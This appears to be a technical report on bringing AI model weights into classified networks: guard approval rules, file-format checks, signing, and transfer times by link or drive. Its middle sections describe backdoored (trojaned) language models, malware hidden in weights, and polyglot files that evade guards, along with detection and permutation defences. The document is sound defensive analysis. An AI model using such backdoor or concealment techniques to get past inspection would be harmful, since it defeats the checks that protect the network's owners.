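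A file is therefore cheapest to support when existing filters can check it under a new rule or schema, like the settings file in the earlier example. A format that needs a new filter also needs laboratory work. Building a new guard is the last resort, and Adam expects that to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars.

Published test times are vague. The Air Force Research Laboratory says X-ARBITOR's assessment took "months", and Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* describes the process as months long, including penetration testing. Both assessments covered whole products. Testing one new filter should take less time, but neither organization says how long.

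### Where people come in

The main concern is harmful content when a file moves up to a more highly classified network, and secrets when it moves down. Software is better than people at finding harmful content, because a person reading the installation guide on screen will probably not notice a macro or a picture built to crash Word. Finding secrets depends more on understanding what the text means. A filter can look for classification markings and forbidden words, but it may miss an unmarked sentence about a ship's arrival date that someone who knows the operation would recognize as classified.

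Department of Defense policy also requires human review where the guard's own capabilities are insufficient. It defines "reliable human review" as a review, by someone who knows the subject, of information intended for transfer from a higher-classification network to a lower one. The reviewer opens the file, checks it against the security policy and approves or rejects its release. The log must make the file traceable to its originator.

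Besides reading a document, reviewers need tools that find or strip hidden content, because a Word file can contain deleted text in its revision history, the author's name in its properties, or the cropped part of a picture. Some downward traffic doesn't need a human reader, because a filter can check all of a message that consists only of a few numbers within fixed limits.

The policy sets no equivalent human review for upward transfers, though a service or site may add one. People mostly get involved when something fails. An administrator can examine a quarantined file to determine whether the file or the rule is at fault. Releasing the file by hand would defeat the purpose of filters that always run, so it is safer to correct the fault and resend it.

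Some organizations apply a two-person rule, which requires two people to approve an action before the system carries it out. DoD Instruction 8540.01 contains no such rule. NIST's catalogue lists it as an optional control called dual authorization, which an agency could adopt for releasing files or changing a guard's rules. The rule protects against a single careless or disloyal reviewer but takes a second person's time for every item. It is most justified for high-to-low releases, since nobody can reliably take back a secret that has reached an unclassified network.

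An authorizing official must approve the use of removable media for transfers between domains, and only designated staff may carry out the transfers. If the official appoints a deputy to give that approval, the deputy must be a colonel, a Navy captain or someone of equivalent rank.

### Permission to connect two networks

A guard that meets Raise the Bar still cannot carry traffic until officials approve the specific connection. DoD Instruction 8540.01 sets the rules. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, gives the practical steps in its *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide (CPG)* (2020). The Army cited a 2023 revision of the guide, so some details may have changed. Networks for Top Secret intelligence, including JWICS, follow separate rules from the Director of National Intelligence.

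An organization that wants a connection first goes to its cross-domain support element, the office that handles such requests for its service or agency. This office can conclude that the organization doesn't need a connection. If it does need one, an official who controls the necessary money and holds the rank of colonel, Navy captain or civilian equivalent signs a statement of the need. An advisory board of technical experts reviews the request and recommends a solution.

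Certified laboratories test the guards. The NSA evaluates the laboratories and carries out or oversees penetration tests, in which specialists try to defeat the guard's protections. Products that pass can join the baseline list, and organizations must choose from it unless they get an exception. A second test takes place where the guard will operate, because a sound product can still be misconfigured or sit on a badly protected network.

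Two authorities then accept the risk. The authorizing official for the system accepts the risk of operating the guard. A Pentagon-wide body, the Information Security Risk Management Committee, accepts the risk of moving data between the domains or delegates that decision to a working group. A local official cannot accept that risk alone because a weak connection at one base could give an attacker a way to reach other users of SIPRNet. The U.S. Army also requires a signature from the official responsible for the network that the guard joins, and forbids its organizations to buy a guard before getting Pentagon approval.

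### Shared services instead of private links

The Department of Defense wants organizations to use shared guards, which it calls enterprise services, wherever these meet the need. Officials should consider a new point-to-point link, a guard that one organization buys and runs for itself, only if no shared service will do, and a newly developed guard only after that. Adam attributes this preference to long-term security and maintenance costs. Each point-to-point link adds a guard that someone has to patch, monitor and eventually replace.

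In October 2018 the Department went further and suspended new point-to-point links. DISA describes an exemption process that ends with the signature of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive. Links for combat conditions and a few low-risk types of link can skip this process.

The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) later applied a similar rule to the cloud. It makes the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency the only provider of cloud cross-domain services to Army organizations, unless the Army's chief information officer grants a waiver. According to the policy, commercial services of this type are already available at Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6.

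DISA offers its software developers a similar service. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the agency had received approval to use an Amazon Web Services guard between its Level 5 and Level 6 software development environments. Users had often moved files by burning CDs. A model bound for a Secret network has to make the same crossing, but the announcement doesn't mention model files or file size limits.

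Shared services also make approval easier for later customers. A new customer needs no further approval if the guard's configuration and authorization stay the same. Since June 2019, a shorter approval process has covered new channels that use the same guard, the same two networks, and the same data type and filter version. The first AI developer to need a new filter would therefore face most of the delay, and a competitor with the same file format could follow fairly quickly.

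DISA requires approval for patches and upgrades to the guard and for added channels or networks, with a lighter procedure for minor patches. The guard handles a patch to an AI model like any other file, so the connection needs no new authorization if the file's format and route are already approved. The model may still need its own approval.

### How long approval takes

The Department of Defense and DISA publish times for parts of the process, but no average time from request to working connection. Other organizations publish a few more times for parts of the process.

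| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| Interim approval for an urgent, mission-critical need | 24–48 hours when necessary (Department of Defense) |
| Notice before a monthly board meeting | 14 days (DISA) |
| Test at the operating site | Normally 2 weeks, within a 90-day window (DISA) |
| Laboratory assessment of a new product | "Months" (Air Force Research Laboratory) |
| Development of a new guard | At least 2–5 years (Adam) |

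A guard that is new to the Department normally goes through three rounds of board review, covering the need, the expected risk, and the results of the site test. Because the boards require 14 days' notice and meet once a month, three rounds take about two and a half months even if every decision is favourable, plus time for the paperwork and the laboratory assessment. A familiar product that needs no extra protections can skip the third round, and the boards can vote electronically on uncontroversial requests.

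Approval lasts up to three years, but DISA authorizes most guards for at most one year at a time and renews the authorization after an annual review. The organization has to confirm each year that it still needs the connection and that the configuration hasn't changed.

Officials can act within days through the emergency route, but it produces only an interim authorization, and the request still has to go through the normal process afterwards. The U.S. Army criticized that process in January 2025, writing that existing procedures had weakened its ability to approve and deliver shared guards quickly.

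## What inspection can establish about a file of model weights

A guard can check the layout of a weight file down to the last byte, but the layout is a tiny part of the file. The rest is numbers that neither a filter nor a person can interpret. How much a guard can check also depends on the file format the developer used.

### Three common formats

Python, the programming language most AI developers use, has a general-purpose method called pickle for saving data. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, uses pickle by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. These instructions can run functions already installed on the computer, so a malicious model file can attack the machine as soon as someone loads it.

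Security researchers have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is still common. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, cite an estimate that about 55% of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, use pickle-based formats. Pickle files are hard to scan. Fickling, a tool that looks for dangerous instructions in them, rates even harmless PyTorch models "likely unsafe", so a guard that rejected every file with that rating would reject harmless models too.

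Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A model's weights usually consist of hundreds or thousands of tensors, which are tables of numbers. According to Docs.rs' *Safetensors*, the format's documentation, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a structured text format, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The header can also hold free-form notes, but the file contains no instructions for the loading program to run.

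GGUF is a third common format, popular for running models on ordinary computers. Its layout differs from that of safetensors, so a guard needs a separate filter for it. *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, a webinar from Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, covers bringing both formats into classified environments. This suggests that Everfox expects customers to move such files, but it isn't evidence that a government laboratory has approved a filter for either format.

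The simplest policy for a classified network is to refuse pickle files. A developer can convert its weights to safetensors before delivery without changing any of the numbers. In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the updated guidance advises organizations to prefer secure file formats.

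### Checking the structure

The standard safetensors reader makes a series of checks that a guard's filter could copy. Docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, the reader's source code, sets them out:

1. The header must be no longer than 100 million bytes and must fit inside the file.
2. The header must be valid JSON with the expected fields.
3. The first tensor must start at the beginning of the data, and each later tensor must start exactly where the previous one ended.
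4. Each tensor's byte range must match its shape and number type.
5. The last tensor must end at the end of the file.

Suppose the header lists a tensor of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers in BF16, a number type that takes 2 bytes. The tensor must occupy exactly

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes.

A 4,096 × 4,096 tensor of 16-bit values takes up 33,554,432 bytes. If it is the first tensor, its byte range must run from 0 to 33,554,432, and the next tensor must start where that range ends. The filter would reject the file if the range were one byte longer, or if the header gave the shape as 4,096 × 4,097. If the file contained only this tensor and had an 80-byte header, its total size would have to be 8 + 80 + 33,554,432 = 33,554,520 bytes, where the first 8 bytes store the header's length.

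The same arithmetic works on a real model, the small language model SmolLM-135M. A tutorial on the programming site Zenn prints part of the model's header. The first tensor has 49,152 × 576 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the range in the header exactly. The header is 30,368 bytes long, while the model's 135 million numbers take up about 540 MB, so a filter can read about one part in 18,000 of the file as text.

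The rule against leftover bytes closes a gap in an early version of the format. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that a safetensors file remained valid after someone appended data to it. An attacker could use this to make a "polyglot", a file that is valid in two formats at once, such as safetensors and ZIP. Polyglots are a particular danger to a guard because it chooses its filters by file type. It might check the file as safetensors, and a high-side program might then open it as a ZIP archive. According to the current documentation on Docs.rs, the tensors must cover all of the data with no holes, specifically to prevent polyglots.

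A guard's operator could set stricter rules than the standard reader does. The reader's header limit of 100 million bytes leaves a lot of room for free-form notes, so the operator could set a much lower limit and allow only approved fields. The filter could also compare the tensor names and shapes with a list supplied by the developer. An update that changed only the numbers would pass under the same list. A model with a different design would need a new list but not a new filter.

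Raise the Bar calls for two independent filters for each type of data, and safetensors is simple enough to make this practical. In the standard reader, the code that checks the tensors' positions and sizes is about 40 lines long. The main difficulty is the header, because the format's documentation leaves some details of the permitted JSON to one software library. The two filters might parse an unusual header differently, and the guard would then reject the file, so a developer should keep its headers plain.

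### Why the numbers defeat inspection

A file of weights can pass every structural check and still contain any numbers at all. A filter for Word documents can look for parts that don't belong, such as a macro in an installation guide, but there are no comparable rules for which numbers belong in a set of weights. A BF16 number has 16 bits, which allow 65,536 patterns. All but 256 of these are ordinary numbers, and the rest stand for infinity or "not a number". The standard safetensors reader accepts all of them. A guard could reject the 256, which would catch some damaged files, but a careful attacker would have no reason to use them.

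A person also cannot review the weights by eye. The numbers look like random noise, and a single one means nothing without the rest of the model. A reviewer reading one number per second without a break would need 194 days to get through the 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, and more than 12,000 years for an 800 GB model with 2-byte numbers.

Researchers have shown that someone can hide data, including malware, in a model's weights with little effect on the model's performance. Malware scanners can miss it because they look for recognizable code, and the hidden data need not be stored in a recognizable form. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) concludes that defenders cannot rely on detecting it. The hidden data does nothing unless another program extracts it from the weights and runs it.

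Harmful behaviour is harder still to find, because it can be stored in the same kind of learned numbers as the rest of the model, with no foreign data in the file. Someone who controls part of the training can train a model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears in its input, and then to act differently. Researchers call this a backdoor or trojan.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, which would suit a guard. It is fast and worked best on small models when the researchers had other models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones.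 Trigger inversion searches for the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computing.

Even a positive result is hard to act on, because a detector may flag a model that nobody has tampered with. Models can pick up exploitable shortcuts from their training data without any attacker. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem and say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. A guard therefore can't certify that a language model is free of backdoors. Testing the model's behaviour after arrival may catch some of what the guard misses, though a backdoor can stay dormant during ordinary tests.

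### Disarming a model file

Guards rebuild documents using a technique called content disarm and reconstruction, which Gilkarov and Dubin applied to pickle files. Their program loads a model under a policy that lists the allowed function calls. It checks each call and its arguments, blocks any that the policy forbids, and keeps loading the rest if it can. It then writes the result to a new file, which can be in safetensors format.

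The program loaded all 129 of the harmless vision, text and audio models it was tested on. It also blocked every attack in a set of 61 malicious files that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face, but only 19 of those files still loaded (9 of 26 plain pickle files and 10 of 35 PyTorch files). Two older tools also blocked every attack but could not load any of the malicious files.

For a guard, blocking the attack matters more than recovering the file, since a developer can send a clean copy. The harmless models in the test were only up to about 2.5 GB, and Gilkarov and Dubin reported no accuracy figures for the rebuilt models. Their design has a separate step for removing data hidden in the weights, but they did not evaluate it in that study.

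They tackled hidden data in a second study, *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025). The method relies on the fact that the order of the values inside a layer of a neural network is arbitrary. If a program reorders the rows of one weight table and makes the matching change to the columns of the next, every value still meets the same weights. For a simple network with weight tables W₁ and W₂,

(W₂Pᵀ) *f*((PW₁)*x*) = W₂ *f*(W₁*x*),

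where *x* is the input, P is the reordering, Pᵀ reverses it, and *f* is a function that the network applies to each value separately. The output stays the same, but any hidden data that depends on the order of the weights gets scrambled.

Gilkarov and Dubin tested NeuPerm on four image-recognition models and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They hid malware in the models with a method that uses error correction to survive small changes to the weights. They measured removal by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the hidden data with the background. The data is unrecoverable when the ratio is below 1. In the 32 infected models for which they published results, the ratio was between 1.3 and 8.1 before NeuPerm was applied and below zero afterward.

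The effect on accuracy was very small. Three of the image models scored exactly the same as before, and the fourth dropped from 69.046% to 69.044%. Llama's score on a reading test fell from 18.09 to 18.01, well within the normal variation between runs. But that test is a weak check because the model scored so low to begin with. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights raised the average score to 22.0, so the test could easily miss real damage.

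*Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed the same kind of defence. Wood and Stringer then found that NeuPerm changes only about 60% of Llama's parameters, and that a random reordering sometimes leaves part of a table where it was. In their tests on another small language model, hidden data sometimes survived NeuPerm. Their own method moves every parameter and prevented recovery in every trial.

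Both methods need a program written for the particular model design. A developer that keeps its design secret would have to supply the program or disclose enough for someone else to write it. Reordering also doesn't remove backdoors, because it preserves what the model computes, including any harmful behaviour learned in training.

### Changing weights that someone has already tested

Disarming a model breaks the developer's signature, just as rebuilding a Word document does. It also changes the file's hash, so a later search of the classified network for the developer's original hash would miss the disarmed copies.

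The altered model may also behave slightly differently from the one the developer tested. The equation above holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Wood and Stringer compared original and reordered models on ordinary text. For three models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, the two versions gave the highest probability to the same next token (a word or part of a word) at about 97% to 99% of positions.

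Small disagreements can add up over a long answer. If the two versions agree on 98.7% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, the chance that a 200-token answer comes out identical is 0.987²⁰⁰, or about 7%. This estimate is rough, since disagreements are most likely where two tokens are almost equally good. Many of the differing answers would be just as useful, but an exact comparison with the developer's test results would often fail.

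Wood and Stringer found that the change was roughly as small as the one caused by the mildest common form of compression. On the smallest model, the disagreements disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Running a large model with 32-bit numbers would take about twice as much memory for the weights.

The developer could avoid much of the conflict by reordering the weights before testing and signing the file, which the guard could then pass unchanged. The government would have to trust the developer to reorder the weights properly, or have its own laboratory do it on the low side before the developer's final tests. Wood and Stringer recommend reordering for models from untrusted sources. If the main worry is tampering with a contracted developer's model in transit, checking a signature is simpler and does not change the weights.

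### Signatures and hash manifests

A signature shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since it was signed. If the developer signs each of a model's files separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old settings file, and both signatures would still be valid. The developer can prevent this by signing a manifest, a single list of all the files and their hashes.

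The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format two months later. The signature is a separate file, so the format works for any kind of model and leaves the weights unchanged.

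To verify a delivery, a high-side program first checks the signature on the manifest with the developer's public key. It then computes the hash of every file and compares it with the one in the manifest. Verification fails if any hash differs. For very large files, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests hashing portions separately, which lets several processors share the work.

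A model's signature can be checked without an internet connection. The OpenSSF format supports keys and certificates that an organization manages itself, so a classified network needs only the right public key. Someone has to install that key beforehand through a trusted route. If the key arrived with the model, an attacker could replace the model, the signature and the key together.

Some other protections depend on a connection to an outside service. Gilkarov and Dubin's *AI-MTD* describes a system that scrambles a model's weights and uses a hash to detect changes. It flagged all 129 altered models in their test. But the recipient has to contact a cloud service to unscramble the weights, so an isolated network would need its own copy of that service.

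According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It is less clear whether the developers that supply the Pentagon use the same signing format.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the developer's private key signed the manifest. Someone who stole the key could sign a malicious model. An insider could also alter the weights between training and signing, so the Coalition recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at release. It also recommends checking the signature both when the model arrives and just before loading it into memory, since someone could change the files in between.

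An old version's signature stays valid after a new version arrives, so a high-side system that checks only signatures would accept the old model if someone reloaded it, by accident or on purpose. The system also needs a list of the versions it may run. TechInformed reports that the joint guidance recommends keeping a registry of verified model versions. Removing the old version from the list could stop a properly configured system from loading it, but would not delete any copies.

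A signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. If a backdoor entered during training, the developer may unknowingly sign it. The Coalition notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can include test results in the signed material. The signature then proves who reported them and that nobody has altered them since, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe them.

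### The software that comes with the weights

The serving software that runs a model is executable code, so a clean result for the weights does not show that the software is safe. NCSC-NZ's joint guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* treats the model and the software as separate components, each with its own risks. For the software, it recommends integrity checks, malware scanning, and tests that examine the code at rest and while it runs. Serving software often depends on many outside libraries, and a flaw or malicious change in any of them could affect the whole system.

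Settings files need checking too. Gilkarov and Dubin describe an attack in which the model file used only permitted functions, but an accompanying settings file caused the computer to download malicious content. The download would fail on a network with no internet access, but a filter should still reject any setting that points to an outside address, because such a setting has no legitimate use on that network.

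Scanners are more useful on software than on weights because they can recognize known malicious code, and testers can also run a suspicious program on an isolated machine. Checking the software also gives some protection against data hidden in the weights, because extracting that data takes a program. But Wood and Stringer warn that such a program could consist mostly of harmless-looking operations on tables of numbers, so a scanner might miss it. A reviewer who reads the source code is more likely to ask why the serving software needs those operations. If the government then builds the software from that code itself, it knows it is running the version the reviewer read.

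## How long a large model takes to cross, by link or by drive

A model's size on disk is roughly

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter,

where the parameters are the learned numbers in the weights. Many developers store each parameter in 2 bytes. Rounding the parameters to 1 byte or half a byte shrinks the files in proportion but slightly changes the model's answers, so a developer that has tested a 2-byte version can't simply send a smaller one.

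Developers of closed models mostly don't publish parameter counts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of the range.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | About 0.5 | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 1 | 670 GB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB |
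| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB |

Some of these models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion. But the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to cross.

A model with 400 billion parameters at 2 bytes each is 800 GB, the size used in the earlier diode examples. It is close in size to Llama 3.1 405B and makes a reasonable test case, though a closed frontier model could be several times larger. The transfer times below grow in proportion to model size.

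### Time on the link

At 8 bits per byte, the 800 GB model is 6.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second (1 Gb/s) needs 6,400 seconds, or about 1.8 hours, to transfer it. At 100 megabits per second (100 Mb/s) the model takes about 18 hours, and at 10 Gb/s about 11 minutes. OPSWAT advertises its *MetaDefender Transfer Guard* at all three speeds, with a 100 Mb/s base model that customers can upgrade to 1 Gb/s and a 10 Gb/s version that runs on larger servers.

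Real transfers take somewhat longer. Microsoft's *Data transfer for large datasets with moderate to high network bandwidth* assumes that a transfer uses 90% of a link's capacity. Error correction on a diode also adds traffic, about 5% in the earlier example. With both adjustments, the 1 Gb/s transfer takes about 2.1 hours. Other traffic on the link could cause a longer delay. If the model gets only a quarter of a shared 1 Gb/s link, the transfer takes about 7 hours.

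### What inspection adds

A guard may have to hold the complete file before it can begin some checks. For example, it cannot compare the file's hash with the developer's until the last byte has arrived. The simplest design finishes each stage before starting the next, so the total time is the sum of the stage times.

Suppose the guard has a 1 Gb/s link on each side and three filters that each read 200 megabytes per second (200 MB/s). The filter speed is an assumption, because vendors don't publish one for weight files. Each link takes 6,400 seconds and each filter takes 4,000, so the total is

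6,400 + (3 × 4,000) + 6,400 = 24,800 seconds,

or about 6.9 hours. Nearly half of that is inspection.

The guard can work much faster if the model arrives as 160 parts of 5 GB each. While one filter reads part 3, the next filter can read part 2 and the outgoing link can send part 1. A part spends 40 seconds on each link and 25 seconds in each filter, so the first part gets through in 155 seconds. After that, a part comes out every 40 seconds, which is the time the slowest stage takes. The total is

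155 + (159 × 40) = 6,515 seconds,

or about 1.8 hours. Inspection now adds only about two minutes to the time the model would need on a single link.

| Speed of both links | One link, no inspection | Guard holds the whole file at each stage | 160 parts moving through together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 17.8 hours | 38.9 hours | 17.9 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 6.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10 Gb/s | 11 minutes | 3.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

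As the bottom row shows, upgrading the link from 1 Gb/s to 10 Gb/s reduces the time for the split model only from 1.8 hours to 1.1, because the filters become the slowest stage. Faster filters would help, and so would a second complete line of filters working on different parts, which would bring the time down to about 35 minutes. Each part would still pass through every filter in order, so this arrangement seems compatible with the Raise the Bar principles, but a government laboratory would have to agree.

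Splitting also saves disk space on the guard, since each stage has to hold only a few 5 GB parts instead of all 800 GB. If one part fails, the operator can resend it in under three minutes, provided someone on the high side is allowed to say which part failed.

### What splitting costs

How a model is split affects whether a guard will accept it. Developers often publish large models as a set of safetensors files, each with its own header and a share of the tensors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, comes as 163 files. A filter can check each file separately. If an operator instead cuts one large file every 5 GB, only the first of the 160 pieces has the header, and the rest are raw numbers with no recognizable file type. A diode would still carry them, but a guard that permits only safetensors would reject them.

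Even if the model is split cleanly, a filter that reads one part at a time can't tell whether a tensor is missing or whether two parts contain different tensors with the same name. If two tensors share a name, the model's behaviour might depend on which one the serving software loaded last. A program on the high side has to check for both problems after the last part arrives.

An attacker could also spread malware over several parts so that no single part matches anything a scanner recognizes. Splitting the weights gives up little protection, because scanners are already poor at finding data hidden in them. This risk is a stronger reason to send the serving software in one piece, which is usually practical because it is much smaller than the weights.

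The parts also need a signed manifest, because an attacker could otherwise mix parts from two versions. If both versions have the same architecture, an old part has the right tensor names and shapes and passes every structural check. The manifest also shows when the set is complete, so nobody loads a model while a part is still in quarantine.

Very small parts cause a different problem. Some organizations store models in a registry, a server that keeps versions of software ready for installation, and the registry may split each upload again. Red Hat's *Preparing your registry to accept large artifacts* says its registry uses 5 MB chunks by default, while some storage services accept at most 10,000 chunks per upload. Together, these limits cap each upload at 50 GB. To store the 800 GB model as one item, an administrator would have to raise the chunk size to at least 80 MB. The 5 GB parts would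 fit without any change.

### Published speeds of guards

The best-known figure for a commercial guard's speed is 9 gigabits per second, though two sources give it as 9 gigabytes. Everfox's datasheet *High Speed Guard* (2025) gives more than 9 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit network. The company's product page, *Segmented, High-Speed Data Transfer for Every Mission*, gives 9 gigabytes, as does *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a 2020 sales brief from Forcepoint, which sold the guard before Everfox. The larger figure looks like a misprint, because 9 gigabytes per second is 72 gigabits per second, too fast for a 10-gigabit connection.

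Neither figure is a good guide to how fast the guard can inspect weights. The Forcepoint brief gives its figure for structured data, and ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, reported the 9-gigabit speed for structured files sent between machines. Such files have a fixed layout that a filter can check quickly. The 2025 datasheet also claims over 9 gigabits per second for a file-streaming protocol designed for large files. But customers write their own inspection rules for this guard, and Everfox doesn't say which rules were running when it reached that speed. At 9 gigabits per second, the 800 GB model would cross in about 12 minutes, which is best read as a minimum.

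The guard also has a "drop box" mode, closer to an ordinary model delivery, in which it watches a folder on a file server and forwards any files that appear there. Everfox rates this mode at 1.8 to 3 TB per hour. In a 2018 datasheet for the same guard, Forcepoint rated it at only 25 to 50 GB per hour, although the headline speed was already 9 gigabits per second. The headline speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast the guard moves ordinary files.

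Another Forcepoint product, Data Guard, had a similar gap between its two ratings. It could carry up to 8.5 gigabits per second over TCP, but its limit for moving files was "200Gb/hr". Read literally, that is 200 gigabits, or 25 GB, per hour. If the company meant gigabytes, the limit was eight times higher.

| Guard and mode | Published rate | Time for 800 GB |
|---|---|---|
| High Speed Guard, file streaming (Everfox, 2025) | Over 9 Gb/s | Under 12 minutes |
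| High Speed Guard, drop box (Everfox, 2025) | 1.8–3 TB per hour | 16–27 minutes |
| High Speed Guard, drop box (Forcepoint, 2018) | 25–50 GB per hour | 16–32 hours |
| Data Guard, file movement (Forcepoint) | Up to "200Gb/hr" | At least 4 hours, or 32 if "Gb" means gigabits |

These figures all come from the vendors. An agency that still runs an older guard could easily need a day or more to transfer a model that a current guard might pass in half an hour.

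Guards for office documents may be even slower. The 2020 brief promotes Forcepoint's Trusted Gateway System, which handles unstructured files such as PDFs, with a rate of "above 1.5 Gigabits in less than six minutes". That is at least about 4 Mb/s, and at that speed the 800 GB model would take almost 18 days. The wording is unclear and the real rate may be much higher, but a guard designed to take documents apart is probably a poor choice for weights.

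Even fewer performance figures are available for government-owned guards. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists "Extremely Large File Transfer" among the uses of its X-ARBITOR guard but gives no size or speed. In 2016, Arnold looked for bandwidth figures for Radiant Mercury and X-ARBITOR's predecessor and found none for either.

### Diodes and cloud services

Diode vendors have an easier job because a diode doesn't have to inspect anything. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises a diode that reaches 10 gigabits of throughput. Arbit (2024), a Danish manufacturer, sells versions for 1 and 10 Gb/s networks, and only the disk space on the two proxies limits file size. Its diode could take the 800 GB model as one file if both proxies had room. The diode in Dave's thesis stops at 20 GB per file, so file-size limits seem to come from each product's software rather than from one-way transfer.

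The large cloud providers sell transfer as a service, so the customer never handles the hardware. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes AWS Diode, which moves data into Amazon's classified cloud regions. The customer puts the files in S3, Amazon's standard storage service, and Diode transfers them from there. Companies could use Diode only to supply the US government with data or services, which seems to cover an AI developer delivering a model. AWS has since marked the paper as historical, so the terms may have changed.

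In that paper, AWS gives no speed or file-size limit for the diode. The 800 GB model should fit in storage as a single S3 object, because AWS's guide to Snowball Edge, a device for shipping data, gives a maximum object size of 5 TB. But the transfer service could have a lower limit than the storage on either side, so a developer would have to ask AWS.

Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Data Transfer. Foster (2023) announced in *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret* that the Department of Defense had authorized it at Impact Level 6 for software artifacts and associated files, among other types of data. The service combines content filters with one-way hardware and lets users drag and drop files in a web portal. Microsoft gave no speed or size limit either. Approval covers particular types of data, but Microsoft didn't say whether model weights count as software artifacts.

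Some deliveries use several of these products together. Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025) describes an automated system that sends software across security domains in bundles, using two types of guard and a diode. The system works with Apollo, Palantir's deployment software. If a model moves in parts through several crossings in a row, the slowest crossing limits the speed. If each crossing has to finish before the next begins, the total time is the sum of the crossing times.

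### Carrying a drive by hand

Someone still has to carry the model when a network has no link at all, or when its link is too slow or has no approval for weight files. The Pentagon calls the designated staff who do this work data transfer agents. Procedures vary, but a careful transfer goes roughly like this:

1. Low-side staff copy the model and its signed manifest to a new encrypted drive and record the drive's serial number.
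2. A transfer agent connects the drive to a scanning station, a separate computer that checks for malware and forbidden file types.
3. The agent carries the drive to the high side and copies the files to a server there.
4. High-side staff check the signature and hashes, and the agent logs the transfer.

Encryption matters more for a model than for most upward traffic because the weights, though still unclassified, may be among the developer's most valuable trade secrets. A thief could copy an unencrypted drive in less than an hour. The password should travel separately from the drive. The scanning station also needs the password, because a scanner can't inspect encrypted files.

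Two incidents help explain why officials are so strict about removable media. In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and malicious software spread to both unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon then banned flash drives for more than a year. In 2010, the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents, some of them onto rewritable CDs, and gave them to WikiLeaks. On a strictly air-gapped network, drives and discs may be the only practical way to bring an attack in or carry secrets out.

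Write-once discs are more secure than drives in two ways. A high-side computer can't add files to a disc after the low side has closed it, and a disc has no built-in controller chip for an attacker to reprogram. But a single-layer DVD holds only 4.7 GB, so the 800 GB model fills 171 of them. If each disc takes five minutes to burn and five to read back, one pair of machines needs more than 28 hours, with someone changing discs throughout. If each disc has a 0.5% chance of being unreadable, the chance that at least one fails is about 58%, and replacing it requires another trip.

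An 800 GB model fits on one modern drive. Microsoft ships encrypted 8 TB solid-state drives to commercial customers for loading data into its cloud. Each has about 7 TB of usable space and a top speed of 430 MB/s. Microsoft doesn't present this as a procedure for classified networks, but the hardware gives a realistic speed. At 430 MB/s, writing the model takes 31 minutes and reading it back takes another 31.

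Copying the model onto the drive and off again therefore takes about an hour. Leaving inspection aside, a courier beats a 100 Mb/s link if the trip takes less than about 16 hours and 40 minutes, and a 1 Gb/s link if it takes less than about 45 minutes. A 10 Gb/s link is faster than any courier because it sends the model in less time than the copying takes. Inspection adds time on either route. Three consecutive scans at 200 MB/s would add 3.3 hours at the scanning station.

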